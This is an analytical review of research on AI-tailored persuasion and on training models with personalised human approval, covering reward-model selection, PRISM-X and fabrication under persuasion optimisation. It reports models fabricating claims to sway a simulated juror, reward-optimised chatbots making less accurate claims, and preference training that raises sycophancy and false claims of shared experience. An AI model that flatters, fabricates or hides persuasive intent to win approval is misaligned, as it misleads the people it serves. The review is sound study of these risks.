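When Xu and colleagues told the model which features every version of a message must mention, matching messages to readers had an effect in nearly every test. They then tried five new topics, with six pairs of messages and three measures of preference for each pair. Matching had a significant effect in 16 of the 18 tests, with the groups differing by 0.27 to 0.68 standard deviations.

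But participants also shared strong preferences. Overall, they preferred the extraverted version of a music festival advertisement by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations. Suppose the overall preference is 0.7, and there are equal numbers of extraverts and introverts, whose preferences differ by 0.5. Extraverts then favour the extraverted version by 0.95 and introverts by 0.45. Matching has a clear statistical effect, but both groups still prefer the same advertisement, so an advertiser would do worse by showing introverts the introverted version.

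In the equation for approval, careless tailoring adds a little rater-specific appeal (G) but reduces shared appeal (S). This could explain why the generic message did better on China and NATO. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) offers weaker evidence that models are better at general appeals than at tailored ones. When humans and models both tailored advertisements to personality, people chose the models' versions 51.1% of the time, a tie. When both used general principles of persuasion, such as authority and scarcity, people chose the models' 59.1% of the time. But the two experiments differed in other ways, and neither compared tailored advertisements with generic ones.

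Misjudging the reader can also make a message less persuasive. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested this in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*. Participants read a short appeal for each of six cancer charities and could give the charities some or all of a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals were generic, and others were matched or deliberately mismatched to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. People wrote half of the appeals, and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest.

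In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones, and falsely tailored ones reduced donations. In the second, with 642 people, each correctly tailored appeal received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic appeal and 11.0% for a falsely tailored one. The gain over generic appeals was statistically significant but came to about a quarter of a cent.

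Tailoring helped only in the second experiment. The AI-written appeals were the same in both, but the human ones were new in the second. In the first, graduates and students trained in behavioural science wrote for assigned groups. In the second, members of the public wrote to persuade people like themselves. Tailoring may have helped there because these writers knew their audience better. The results can't confirm this, because the benefit of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and AI appeals, and the difference between the experiments may also be partly due to chance.

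### How large is a matching effect?

Simchon and colleagues found a small effect that can look large or negligible. Each standard deviation of mismatch between a person's openness and the openness of an advertisement written by ChatGPT lowered the advertisement's rating by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

For someone whose openness is one standard deviation above average, an advertisement aimed at people one standard deviation below average is off by two standard deviations and loses 0.06 points compared with a perfect match. An advertisement aimed at the average person is off by one and loses 0.03. Comparing the matched advertisement with its opposite therefore makes tailoring look twice as valuable as comparing it with the average one. Someone of average openness gains nothing from tailoring, because the average advertisement already fits.

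Simchon and colleagues used simulated ratings to estimate how many more people a better-matched advertisement would persuade. They calculated that moving from the median mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000, and moving from the worst match to the best would persuade another 11,405. They counted people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement rose above 3, the middle of the scale. Someone whose rating moved from just below 3 to just above it would count as persuaded, but may not have changed their mind about any policy.

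The first figure can be roughly reproduced. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.26, close to those in the later experiments by Carrella and colleagues. If openness scores for people and advertisements also follow bell curves, the median mismatch is about 0.95 standard deviations. For the original Facebook advertisements, each standard deviation of mismatch lowered ratings by up to 0.08 points, so removing the median mismatch would add up to 0.076 points and move about 2,350 people in 100,000 above the midpoint. With ChatGPT's figure of 0.03 points per standard deviation, only about 880 people would move above it. The published figure of 2,490 therefore probably describes the advertisements that people had written.

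Stafford objects that even a real effect of this size is unimportant next to the other differences in the data. A replotting of the results shows that ratings varied most from person to person, considerably between advertisements, and much less with matching. The variation between people doesn't affect which message gets higher ratings. The variation between advertisements is a stronger objection, because anyone who wants higher ratings should look for a better advertisement before adapting a mediocre one to each reader.

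Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that their effects are small, but argue that a fraction of a percent can decide an election. That is true, though finding a better generic message might change more votes. A campaign can also do both by choosing a strong message first and then adapting it. The smartwatch advertisements show that adapting a message can weaken it, and that specifying the main features in the prompt can reduce this risk.

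### Ratings and changes of opinion

Most of the clearest gains from tailoring are in ratings of how persuasive a message seems. Simchon and colleagues defend such ratings by citing an analysis in which the ratings correlated at 0.41 with measures of attitudes or intentions, a real but loose connection. Critics cited by Carrella and colleagues add that even if people who find a message persuasive are more likely to be persuaded by it, the messages with the highest ratings are not necessarily the ones that change the most minds.

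Matz and colleagues found that tailoring a message to its reader can raise ratings without a detectable effect on what people say they would pay or donate. In one experiment, each participant rated several iPhone advertisements and said how much they would pay for the phone. A person one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more after seeing the extraverted advertisement. The researchers then ran a stricter, preregistered test (one whose plan they had published in advance), in which 320 people each saw only one iPhone advertisement and one political speech. Tailoring still raised the ratings of both, with standardised effects of 0.25 for the advertisement and 0.23 for the speech. The effects on what people said they would pay or donate were 0.04 and 0.08, neither distinguishable from zero.

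This is a reason to discount the ratings if the concern is elections, but they are arguably the better evidence about training on human approval, because the rater's judgement is the reward. A rater who finds an answer convincing will mark it up whether or not it changes their mind. Tailoring could therefore raise approval even if studies find no effect on opinion.

Few experiments have asked people to rate tailored messages and good generic ones, which would be the most relevant test. The donation study did so twice, using a seven-point scale, and found no gain from tailoring by GPT-4.5. In the second experiment, generic appeals averaged 4.94. Appeals tailored to four facts about the reader averaged 4.93 when the facts were right and 4.55 when they were wrong. The appeals were at most 280 characters long, though, which left little room for tailoring.

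### What the model knows about the reader

These experiments can't reliably show whether personality or demographics is more useful for tailoring messages, because none of them gave one model personality data for some readers and demographic data for others while keeping everything else the same. In the first table, tailoring to personality seems to work and tailoring to demographics doesn't, but the personality experiments also used mismatched comparisons and ratings. The debate experiment used only demographics and party, and it produced the most promising estimate against a generic opponent.

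Argyle and colleagues found that a six-turn conversation with GPT-4 changed attitudes about as much as a single generic message, even though GPT-4 had each person's background and could respond to what they wrote. Tailoring may have worked better in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues because they were longer or because people had to defend a position, but that result may also have been chance. When Salvi and colleagues compared features such as tone and analytical language, GPT-4's arguments were very similar with and without personal information, so it is unclear what the information changed.

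Wei, Qu and colleagues' *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) tested messages tailored to people's physical reactions as well as their words. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each held four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size at every turn, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Before participants knew about the signals, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had them (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, participants' opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the signals. Opinions moved at least one point in its direction in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

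These effects are far larger than those in the other experiments, and both ratings and opinions improved compared with a version of the same chatbot without the signals. But the study had only 24 participants, and the non-adaptive version lacked the instructions as well as the signals. The adaptive version also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which might persuade people regardless of their heart rate. The signals evidently did change what the model wrote. In an earlier check, judges recognised adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of replies when the model had both signals and instructions, but in only 15.1% when it had instructions alone. Researchers could test whether the signals must come from the reader by giving the model another person's heart rate, which would be equivalent to the false tailoring that Hackenburg and Margetts used.

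In all the political experiments, the model had to argue for a fixed position, such as support for NATO, and could adapt only its reasons and tone. An assistant trained on approval can also adapt its conclusion, as in the example where it promised a distrustful rater lower blood pressure without tablets.

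## A reward model trained on changes of opinion

Unlike the experiments on tailored messages, RLHF uses people's reactions to find out which answers succeed. The closest persuasion experiment to RLHF appears in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a conversation would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose a chatbot's replies. Their three studies had 76,977 participants in the UK and covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. (Some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different individuals.)

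### From conversations to a reward model

Each participant read a policy, such as cutting Britain's carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They rated it on three scales from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. A chatbot then argued for the policy for two to ten turns, with instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Participants then rated the policy again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group, most of whom chatted about a non-political topic such as cats and dogs.

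The training data were 56,283 conversations from the first study. The researchers trained GPT-4o to predict the final change of opinion from the conversation up to each turn. They also trained it to predict what the person would write next, whether the person would give the latest message a thumbs-up, and how the person would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument and empathy. The researchers added these tasks to stop the reward model from overfitting, or memorising accidents of the training data.

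The later studies used best-of-n selection at every turn of the conversation. The chatbot wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model predicted would be most persuasive.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, fine-tuning models to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had changed people's opinions more than expected from their backgrounds and starting opinions. This added only 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

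### Large gains for open models, small ones for commercial models

The table shows how many points each model moved opinion. The two Llama models have publicly available weights, so the researchers could train them themselves. The others are commercial models, including some of the most advanced of early 2025.

| Model | Study | Without reward model | With reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
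| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 5.93 | 8.97 | 3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 7.64 | 9.76 | 2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.44 | 11.50 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 8.62 | 8.89 | 0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.51 | 11.78 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 11.76 | 12.74 | 0.98 |

Across the two Llama models, with and without the imitation training, the reward model added 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75) to an effect of 7.3 points. It made the small Llama, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the commercial models, it added 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05) to an effect of 9.8 points.

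Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. That fits the selection formula, in which the gain is proportional to the spread among the candidates. The best of twelve draws from a bell curve averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, which is a small gain if the twelve replies are nearly equally good.

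The number of candidates explains much less. Going from 12 to 20 candidates raises the expected advantage only from 1.63 to 1.87 standard deviations, but the average gain for commercial models rose from −0.08 points in the second study to 0.80 in the third. The difference between the studies could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the second study's gain runs from −1.05 to 0.88.

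Commercial models may also have had less left to learn, because their developers had already trained them extensively. Ordinary development can change persuasiveness a great deal. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. This difference is larger than the gain from the reward model for any model in the table. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute it to OpenAI's later training, but nobody outside the company can tell which part of that training was responsible.

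### Three ways of using information about the person

The researchers tested three ways of tailoring the chatbot's replies to each person. The simplest put the person's initial rating and written reasons into the chatbot's prompt. The second fine-tuned the chatbot on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with information about the participant: their rating and reasons, age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and how important they considered the issue. The third trained the reward model on the same kinds of information, so that it could learn which replies worked on which people. In the later studies, a random half of conversations used this information.

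Averaged over all methods and studies, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. The earlier experiments on tailored political messages could not have detected a gain this small, so their null results do not conflict with it.

Six of the eleven estimates come from models that had neither the imitation training nor the reward model. They range from −0.20 to 0.77 points. The table gives the other five.

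| Use of the information | Models | Gain from tailoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Llama | 0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
| Reward model | Llama | 0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| Fine-tuning and reward model | Llama | 0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| Reward model | Commercial, study 2 | 0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| Reward model | Commercial, study 3 | 0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

No estimate exceeds one point, although several intervals extend above that. Tailoring may have worked better with the reward model. The average estimate, weighted by precision, is 0.67 points for the four conditions with the reward model and 0.36 for the other seven, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

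For the Llama models with the reward model, tailoring contributed about a tenth of the total persuasive effect of roughly nine points, but perhaps a third of what optimisation added. The reward model's average gain of 2.32 points combines conversations that used personal information with others that did not. Separating them suggests that the reward model added about 1.9 points without the information and that tailoring added another 0.9, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.5. The figures for commercial models are too imprecise for the same calculation.

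Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the pooled result as support for theories in which people respond to messages in much the same way. The results for two of their prompts that required the chatbot to adapt to the individual also fit those theories. A prompt to draw out the person's views before arguing moved opinion 1.53 points less than a prompt that simply asked the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible, and a prompt to appeal to the person's own moral values moved it 0.78 points less.

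The experiment could understate what tailoring can do, because even in its untailored conversations the chatbot and the reward model could both read everything the person typed. The 0.43 points therefore measure what background information added to what the conversation revealed. GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points more in conversation than with a 200-word message. Some of that advantage may have come from responding to the individual, but it may equally have come from having nine minutes to present arguments.

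Second, the reward model had little data on most subjects. The first study's conversations covered ten issues in depth, but most of the 707 issues had only about 40 conversations each, far too few to learn which argument about, say, housing works best on older conservatives. The data also included only one final change of opinion per conversation, which made it hard to learn which of several replies had caused the change. Training on such data favours general habits that work on most people and most subjects.

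### More claims, and fewer of them accurate

One such habit was making more factual claims. The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out all 466,769 statements that could be checked. A version of the model with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, these scores correlated at 0.84 with the average judgement of two professional fact-checkers.

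Using the reward model with Llama added 1.15 claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 3.13). If a conversation would otherwise contain five claims, 75% of them accurate, the reward model would increase the number of accurate claims from 3.75 to about 4.5 and the number of inaccurate claims from 1.25 to about 1.7. For commercial models, the reward model had no clear effect on accuracy and added few claims.

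Prompts had much larger effects. The most persuasive prompt, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. It also led the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation. Of these, 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

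However, the number of claims probably explains only a small part of what the reward model learned. At 0.30 points each, 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. Much of the rest may have come from more relevant facts or clearer arguments.

A later experiment gives more direct evidence that the quantity of information matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI only when it was limited to human reply speed and message length.

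The facts-and-evidence prompt also works with a newer model. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), a GPT-5.6 model given this prompt talked to 1,500 British adults. Support for the model's position rose by 12.6 points among people who received no disclosure about the chatbot, and by 6.3 points among those who had read its instructions to persuade them. The researchers chose issues on which people were relatively easy to persuade, so these figures aren't evidence that the newer model is more persuasive than the older ones.

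### Did the false claims do the persuading?

Accuracy could have fallen because false claims persuade people better than true ones, or because a chatbot that makes more claims runs short of well-supported ones. If the second explanation is right, the errors are a by-product of persuasion, and a developer could remove them without making the chatbot less persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the larger Llama to use fabricated information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points compared with the ordinary prompt for facts and evidence, but did not increase persuasion. The estimated change in persuasion was −0.73 points, with a confidence interval from −1.74 to 0.28.

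This is a weak test because the instruction hardly changed what the chatbot did. Conversations with the facts-and-evidence prompt contained about nine claims in that study, so an increase of 2.51 percentage points in the share of false claims means roughly one more false claim in every four conversations. At the top of the confidence interval, replacing a true claim with a false one would add about 1.2 points of persuasion, so the test cannot rule out an effect four times as large as the 0.30 points associated with an average extra claim.

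The researchers also compared all their experimental conditions and found that those with more false claims were not more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. In the third study, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 more points of persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with 0.01. This evidence is also imperfect, since weaker models make more errors and may be less persuasive for other reasons. The problem is probably worst in the first study, where the smallest model was accurate only 40% of the time and barely changed anyone's mind.

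The imitation training raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points without making the chatbot any less persuasive. Together with the other results, this favours the by-product explanation for people talking to these chatbots, though none of the results is conclusive.

Longer optimisation may produce a different result. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models as prosecutors in historical criminal cases. The reward was mainly how far another language model, playing a juror, moved towards conviction. When the juror was initially sceptical, the prosecutors' fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six after 100 training steps. Fabrication was among the strategies most strongly associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, although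 honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with them.

The experiments differ in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so each successful fabrication makes the next one more likely, whereas the reward model for Llama could only select from replies Llama would have written anyway. The juror was also a program, and people may be harder to fool. Wei and colleagues also found that their models became worse at recognising their own fabrications as training continued, so not every false claim was a deliberate lie.

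### Opinion change compared with approval

Training on ratings could produce larger gains than this experiment found. Hackenburg and colleagues regard the reward model's gains as a lower limit because all the candidate replies in a conversation followed one randomly chosen style of argument. The reward model could pick the best story from a storytelling chatbot, but it could not switch to facts and evidence. It therefore could not tailor the style to the person by giving stories to people who like stories and statistics to people who prefer statistics.

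The participants were British crowd-workers who had agreed to take part in a study. Weighting the results to match the census for age, sex and education made almost no difference to the comparison between models of different sizes. It is harder to adjust for the study's restriction to political questions. These often have good arguments on both sides, so a chatbot can be both persuasive and accurate, whereas a chatbot that argues for the wrong answer to a medical or mathematical question has to mislead.

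Opinion change and approval are different targets, but they overlap. Participants who talked to Llama with the reward model agreed more strongly that they had learned a lot, by 3.28 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 4.00), even though its replies were slightly less accurate. Selecting replies for persuasion therefore also improved something close to an approval rating.

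As in the earlier political experiments, the chatbot had to argue for an assigned position, so it could not win approval by agreeing with people who held the opposite view. Most people contributed only one or two conversations, so the reward model could learn about types of people but very little about any individual's tastes.

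## Models tuned to the preferences of individual raters

While the persuasion experiments measured changes of opinion, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured approval in *PRISM-X*. They trained one language model on many people's pooled preferences, and another that also learned something about each person. Then 530 of the same people rated both models without knowing which was which. The gap between the ratings is the most direct estimate so far of how much a model's ratings improve when it learns individual raters' tastes.

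### How a model can learn one person's preferences

The training data came from PRISM, a dataset that some of the same researchers published in 2024. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves and how they wanted an AI to behave, then held conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own prompts and rated up to four answers to the first prompt in each conversation on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued with the model they had rated highest, rating two more answers at each turn. The dataset contains 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations, about 46 ratings and five conversations per person.

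Both trained models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on general preferences. The pooled model then went through direct preference optimization. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y) the probability that the starting model gives it. Define a score

s(y) = β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where β is a constant, set here to 0.5. If someone preferred answer A to answer B, the penalty is

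−ln σ(s(A) − s(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the same curve as in an ordinary reward model. The formula does not depend on who made the choice.

The personalised model has an extra input, an embedding for each person, which is a long list of numbers that training adjusts. It goes in front of the prompt, takes up as much room as ten tokens, and affects the answer much as extra text would. Let s(y, u) be the score when the model has person u's embedding, and s(y, 0) the score when it has a generic embedding that serves for everyone. The penalty becomes

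−[α ln σ(s(A, u) − s(B, u)) + (1 − α) ln σ(s(A, 0) − s(B, 0))]

When α is 0.5, half the penalty depends on how well the model predicts this person's choice using their embedding, and half on how well it predicts the choice without information about who is choosing.

Suppose Maria prefers A to B. With Maria's embedding, training has so far made A four times as likely as it was and B half as likely, but with the generic embedding it has changed neither. The gap for Maria is 0.5 × ln 8, or 1.04, which gives a 74% chance of choosing A and a penalty of 0.30. The generic gap is zero, which gives a 50% chance and a penalty of 0.69. The total penalty is the average, about 0.50. Training can reduce it by changing Maria's embedding or the model that everybody uses.

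An embedding contains tens of thousands of numbers, far too many to learn from 46 ratings. Each person's embedding is therefore a weighted mixture of ten components that all users share. Everyone's data shape the components, and Maria's ratings mainly determine her ten weights.

### Blind ratings of four models

In September 2025, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to compare four models: the pooled model, the personalised model, the unmodified Llama (the base model), and a prompted model whose instructions described the participant. The description gave a few demographic facts and, for some participants, also included their own statement of how an AI should behave and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their earlier conversations. The prompted model was either the same small Llama or a 70-billion-parameter version.

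Each person took part in four sessions: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. They wrote an opening prompt, saw answers from four models side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share of first answers chosen as favourite | Rating compared with the base model | 95% confidence interval |
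|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | 4.47 to 7.10 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | 3.00 to 5.65 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −4.93 to −2.30 |

Training on preferences clearly worked, but pooled training alone achieved three-quarters of the personalised model's advantage. The personalised model scored 1.46 points higher than the pooled one (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 2.8). When people's favourite first answer came from one of these two models, it came from the personalised one 53% of the time. By the end of the conversations, people ranked the personalised model above the pooled one in an estimated 51% of comparisons (interval 49% to 53%).

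Even a gap of 1.46 points may be too high. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message instead of a reply, and the pooled model produced more of these errors than the others. The main analysis keeps the affected conversations and applies the same correction to every model. The gap fell to 0.9 points when Kirk and colleagues excluded those conversations, and to 0.4 when they excluded every participant who had seen an error. The personalised model's small lead in first answers did not shrink in the same way.

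It is also unclear whether the gap comes from information about the person, because the two models had different training formulas as well as different inputs. Researchers could find out by running the personalised model with somebody else's embedding, the equivalent of false tailoring. None of the four models was tested this way.

The prompted model did badly mainly because its answers were short. Its first answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the base model. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues found that people were about as likely to choose the prompted model as the base model, though they still rated it 2 points lower. People also rated the large prompted model 6 points below the small one. But the researchers had not tuned their prompts or used a frontier model, so their results are weak evidence about the memory features of commercial chatbots, which rely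 on the same basic method.

### What preference training changed

To find out what the trained models had learned, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score every conversation from 1 to 10 on sycophancy and several other traits. These included relationship-seeking (behaving like a companion, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences), specificity (giving concrete content that fitted the user's situation) and opinionatedness (taking clear positions).

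The table compares the two trained models with the other two. The middle column shows how strongly each feature was associated with higher ratings when the other features were held constant. Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough estimate of how much each change contributed to approval.

| Feature | Change with preference training | Rating points per unit of the feature | Implied contribution |
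|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 points |
| Length of all replies | +297 characters | 0.64 per 100 characters | 1.9 points |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 points |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 points |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | 0.06 | None |

The contributions add up to 6.0 points, most of the 6.9 points by which the trained models beat the other two on average. But they are only correlations. People also talk for longer to a model they like, so approval probably explains some of the apparent effect of length. First answers avoid this problem because people chose among them before the conversations diverged. Among those answers, each extra 100 characters went with 57% higher odds of being the favourite.

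More specific answers may well be better, since advice that fits someone's circumstances is usually more useful than a platitude, but a model can also sound specific by inventing details. Extra length can add useful information or padding. Sycophancy doesn't make an answer better, because the researchers define it as agreement and praise that the user's message doesn't merit. Relationship-seeking doesn't make an answer more correct either, and a chatbot that claims to have shared someone's experience is saying something false. It may still be reasonable to want warmth from a conversation about emotional wellbeing.

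Nobody checked the facts in the answers, so the higher ratings show that approval rose, but not whether or how correctness (T) changed. Many of the conversations were about values and feelings, where there may be no correct answer.

Most of what the models learned looks like shared appeal (S), because pooled training was enough to produce it. Agreement is the exception, since it pleases different people with different answers. However, the personalised model had the highest average scores of the four models for sycophancy, relationship-seeking and specificity.

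Length also explains part of the personalised model's lead. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues found that the pooled model scored 2.54 points higher than the base model and the personalised model 3.26 points higher, which halves the gap between them to 0.72. They take the personalised model's remaining advantage over the base model as a sign that the embeddings capture tastes beyond a liking for long answers. That is possible, but the pooled model kept an advantage too. In the final rankings, after the same adjustment, both models had 1.19 times the base model's odds of coming first.

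### Why the gap might be larger elsewhere

The pooled model may already have tailored its answers. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the model could learn what kind of answer people who raise a given subject tend to like. Kirk and colleagues point out that this would have helped anyone who returned with the same interests and style. The 1.46 points therefore measure what knowing the person's identity added to what the prompt revealed, and the full value of tailoring could be larger.

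The personalised model also had little data about each person, since five conversations reveal far less than the hundreds of prompts that each InstructGPT contractor judged. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which describes another method of personalising reward models, used at most 100 or 150 training comparisons from each person who compared summaries of Reddit posts, but kept all the data from PRISM's users because each had provided so little. With more data, a model might not need to describe everybody as a mixture of the same ten components. Its developers could also give individual choices more than the half weight they received here.

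The preferences were nearly two years old by the time of the experiment, but this was probably a minor problem. When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still described their views. Their experience with language models had changed more. The share who used them every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and people may react differently to a chatbot's style once they are used to it. A model with 8 billion parameters may also be less able than a larger one to apply the preferences it has learned.

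However, the experiment favoured personalisation in one respect, since everyone who judged the personalised model had supplied some of its training data. A new user would have received the generic embedding, so the model could have tailored its responses only to what was in their prompt.

### Do tastes differ in only a few ways?

Tailoring a model to each rater would need much less data per person if a few preferences accounted for most differences between people. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) report in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* that 21 categories account for more than 89% of the variation in preferences between individuals. They took 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena and asked GPT-4o what might explain each one. This produced 4,469 differently worded preferences, which GPT-4o sorted into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 that appeared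 in at least 1% of the data. Clarity was a reason for 48% of choices, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and conciseness for 15%.

The 89% is the share of the 4,469 preferences that fall into those categories, not a share of the differences between people, because the method never compared one person's choices with another's. No one asked the original raters for their reasons. As a check, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 other people some of the choices and a list of possible explanations. They selected GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time. The list is therefore a plausible summary of why people prefer one answer to another, but two people can both value thoroughness and conciseness and still disagree about which matters more.

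A short list of preferences would not necessarily make tailoring less valuable. If people differ only in the weights they give to a few shared qualities, a model can work out the weights from a few choices. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, built a method on this idea. They write person i's reward for an answer as

r_i = λ_i1 φ_1 + λ_i2 φ_2 + … + λ_iJ φ_J

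Each φ is a quality that the reward model learns to score from many people's comparisons, and each λ is the weight person i gives it. If φ_1 happened to measure detail and φ_2 warmth, someone with weights of 2 and −1 would like detailed, impersonal answers. A new user compares answers in pairs. The method selects each pair to reduce the uncertainty about that user's weights as much as possible, and it needs only 10 to 20 comparisons.

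Real users preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. *FSPO* (2025) personalises a model from a few examples of a user's choices. In its preliminary human test, people preferred the personalised answers to the original model's 68% of the time. Both rates are higher than in PRISM-X, where the personalised model beat the base model in an estimated 59% of comparisons.

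But the pooled model in PRISM-X beat the base model in an estimated 58% of comparisons without any individual embeddings. A high win rate over a default model can therefore come almost entirely from learning what most people like. *FSPO* comes closer to separating the effect of personalisation from that of learning what most people like. Its personalised model beat a model trained on a diverse range of viewpoints from the same dataset 72% of the time. That other model had learned by imitating answers, though, so the result may reflect the training method as much as the personalisation.

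*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) compares pooled and individual tastes directly, but on a very small scale. Its researchers trained one reward model on the choices of all 21 workers, then split the workers into two groups by taste and trained a model for each. The pooled model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and the group models 53.2% and 52.7%. All three results are so close to guessing that the comparison reveals little.

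Many other tests of personalisation use language models in place of people, which is risky for a question about individual taste. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and asked it to rank the four models as that person would, based on the same conversations. It put the four models in nearly the right order overall, but it ranked the pooled model above the personalised one. It identified a person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In *FSPO*, the personalised model's win rate was 82.6% with an automated judge and 68% with people.

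People aren't perfectly consistent in their judgements. In PRISM-X, participants gave their highest rating and first-place ranking to the same model in only 68.8% of sessions, though they gave both within minutes of each other. Some of what looks like individual taste in a single judgement is therefore noise, which personalisation can't predict. Other people are also a poor substitute for the user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, trained annotators judging answers personalised for someone else agreed with one another only moderately.

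### Five days of personalised advice

The PRISM-X sessions took less than an hour in total, and personalisation might matter more to someone who uses a chatbot every day. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of each person's earlier conversations. Another group's chatbot had a profile of each person, based on a long questionnaire about their life, personality and habits. The control group's chatbot had neither.

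People noticed the personalisation, rating the chatbot with memories 0.67 standard deviations more personalised than the control version and the one with profiles 0.79 more. But they didn't feel closer to either chatbot than to the control, or find either one detectably more competent, useful, appropriate or likeable. Over the five days, all three groups felt closer to their chatbot and came to see it as more useful and competent, at about the same rate.

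These results rule out large benefits but not small ones. The 95% confidence interval for the extra closeness from the questionnaire profile runs from about −0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. That range includes an effect the size of the gap between the personalised and pooled models in PRISM-X, which was about 0.07 on a similar scale. The chatbots also received only information about people and were not trained on their approval, so the study is closer to the prompted model in PRISM-X than to the personalised one.

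Personalisation did affect some behaviour. Over the five days, the number of personal details people revealed rose faster with the chatbot that had memories. In a task on the last day, Akbulut and colleagues asked people to list alternative uses for a household object with the chatbot's help. People who had used the chatbot with memories accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than the control group, but no more of its impossible ones. The researchers had not planned to compare plausible suggestions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

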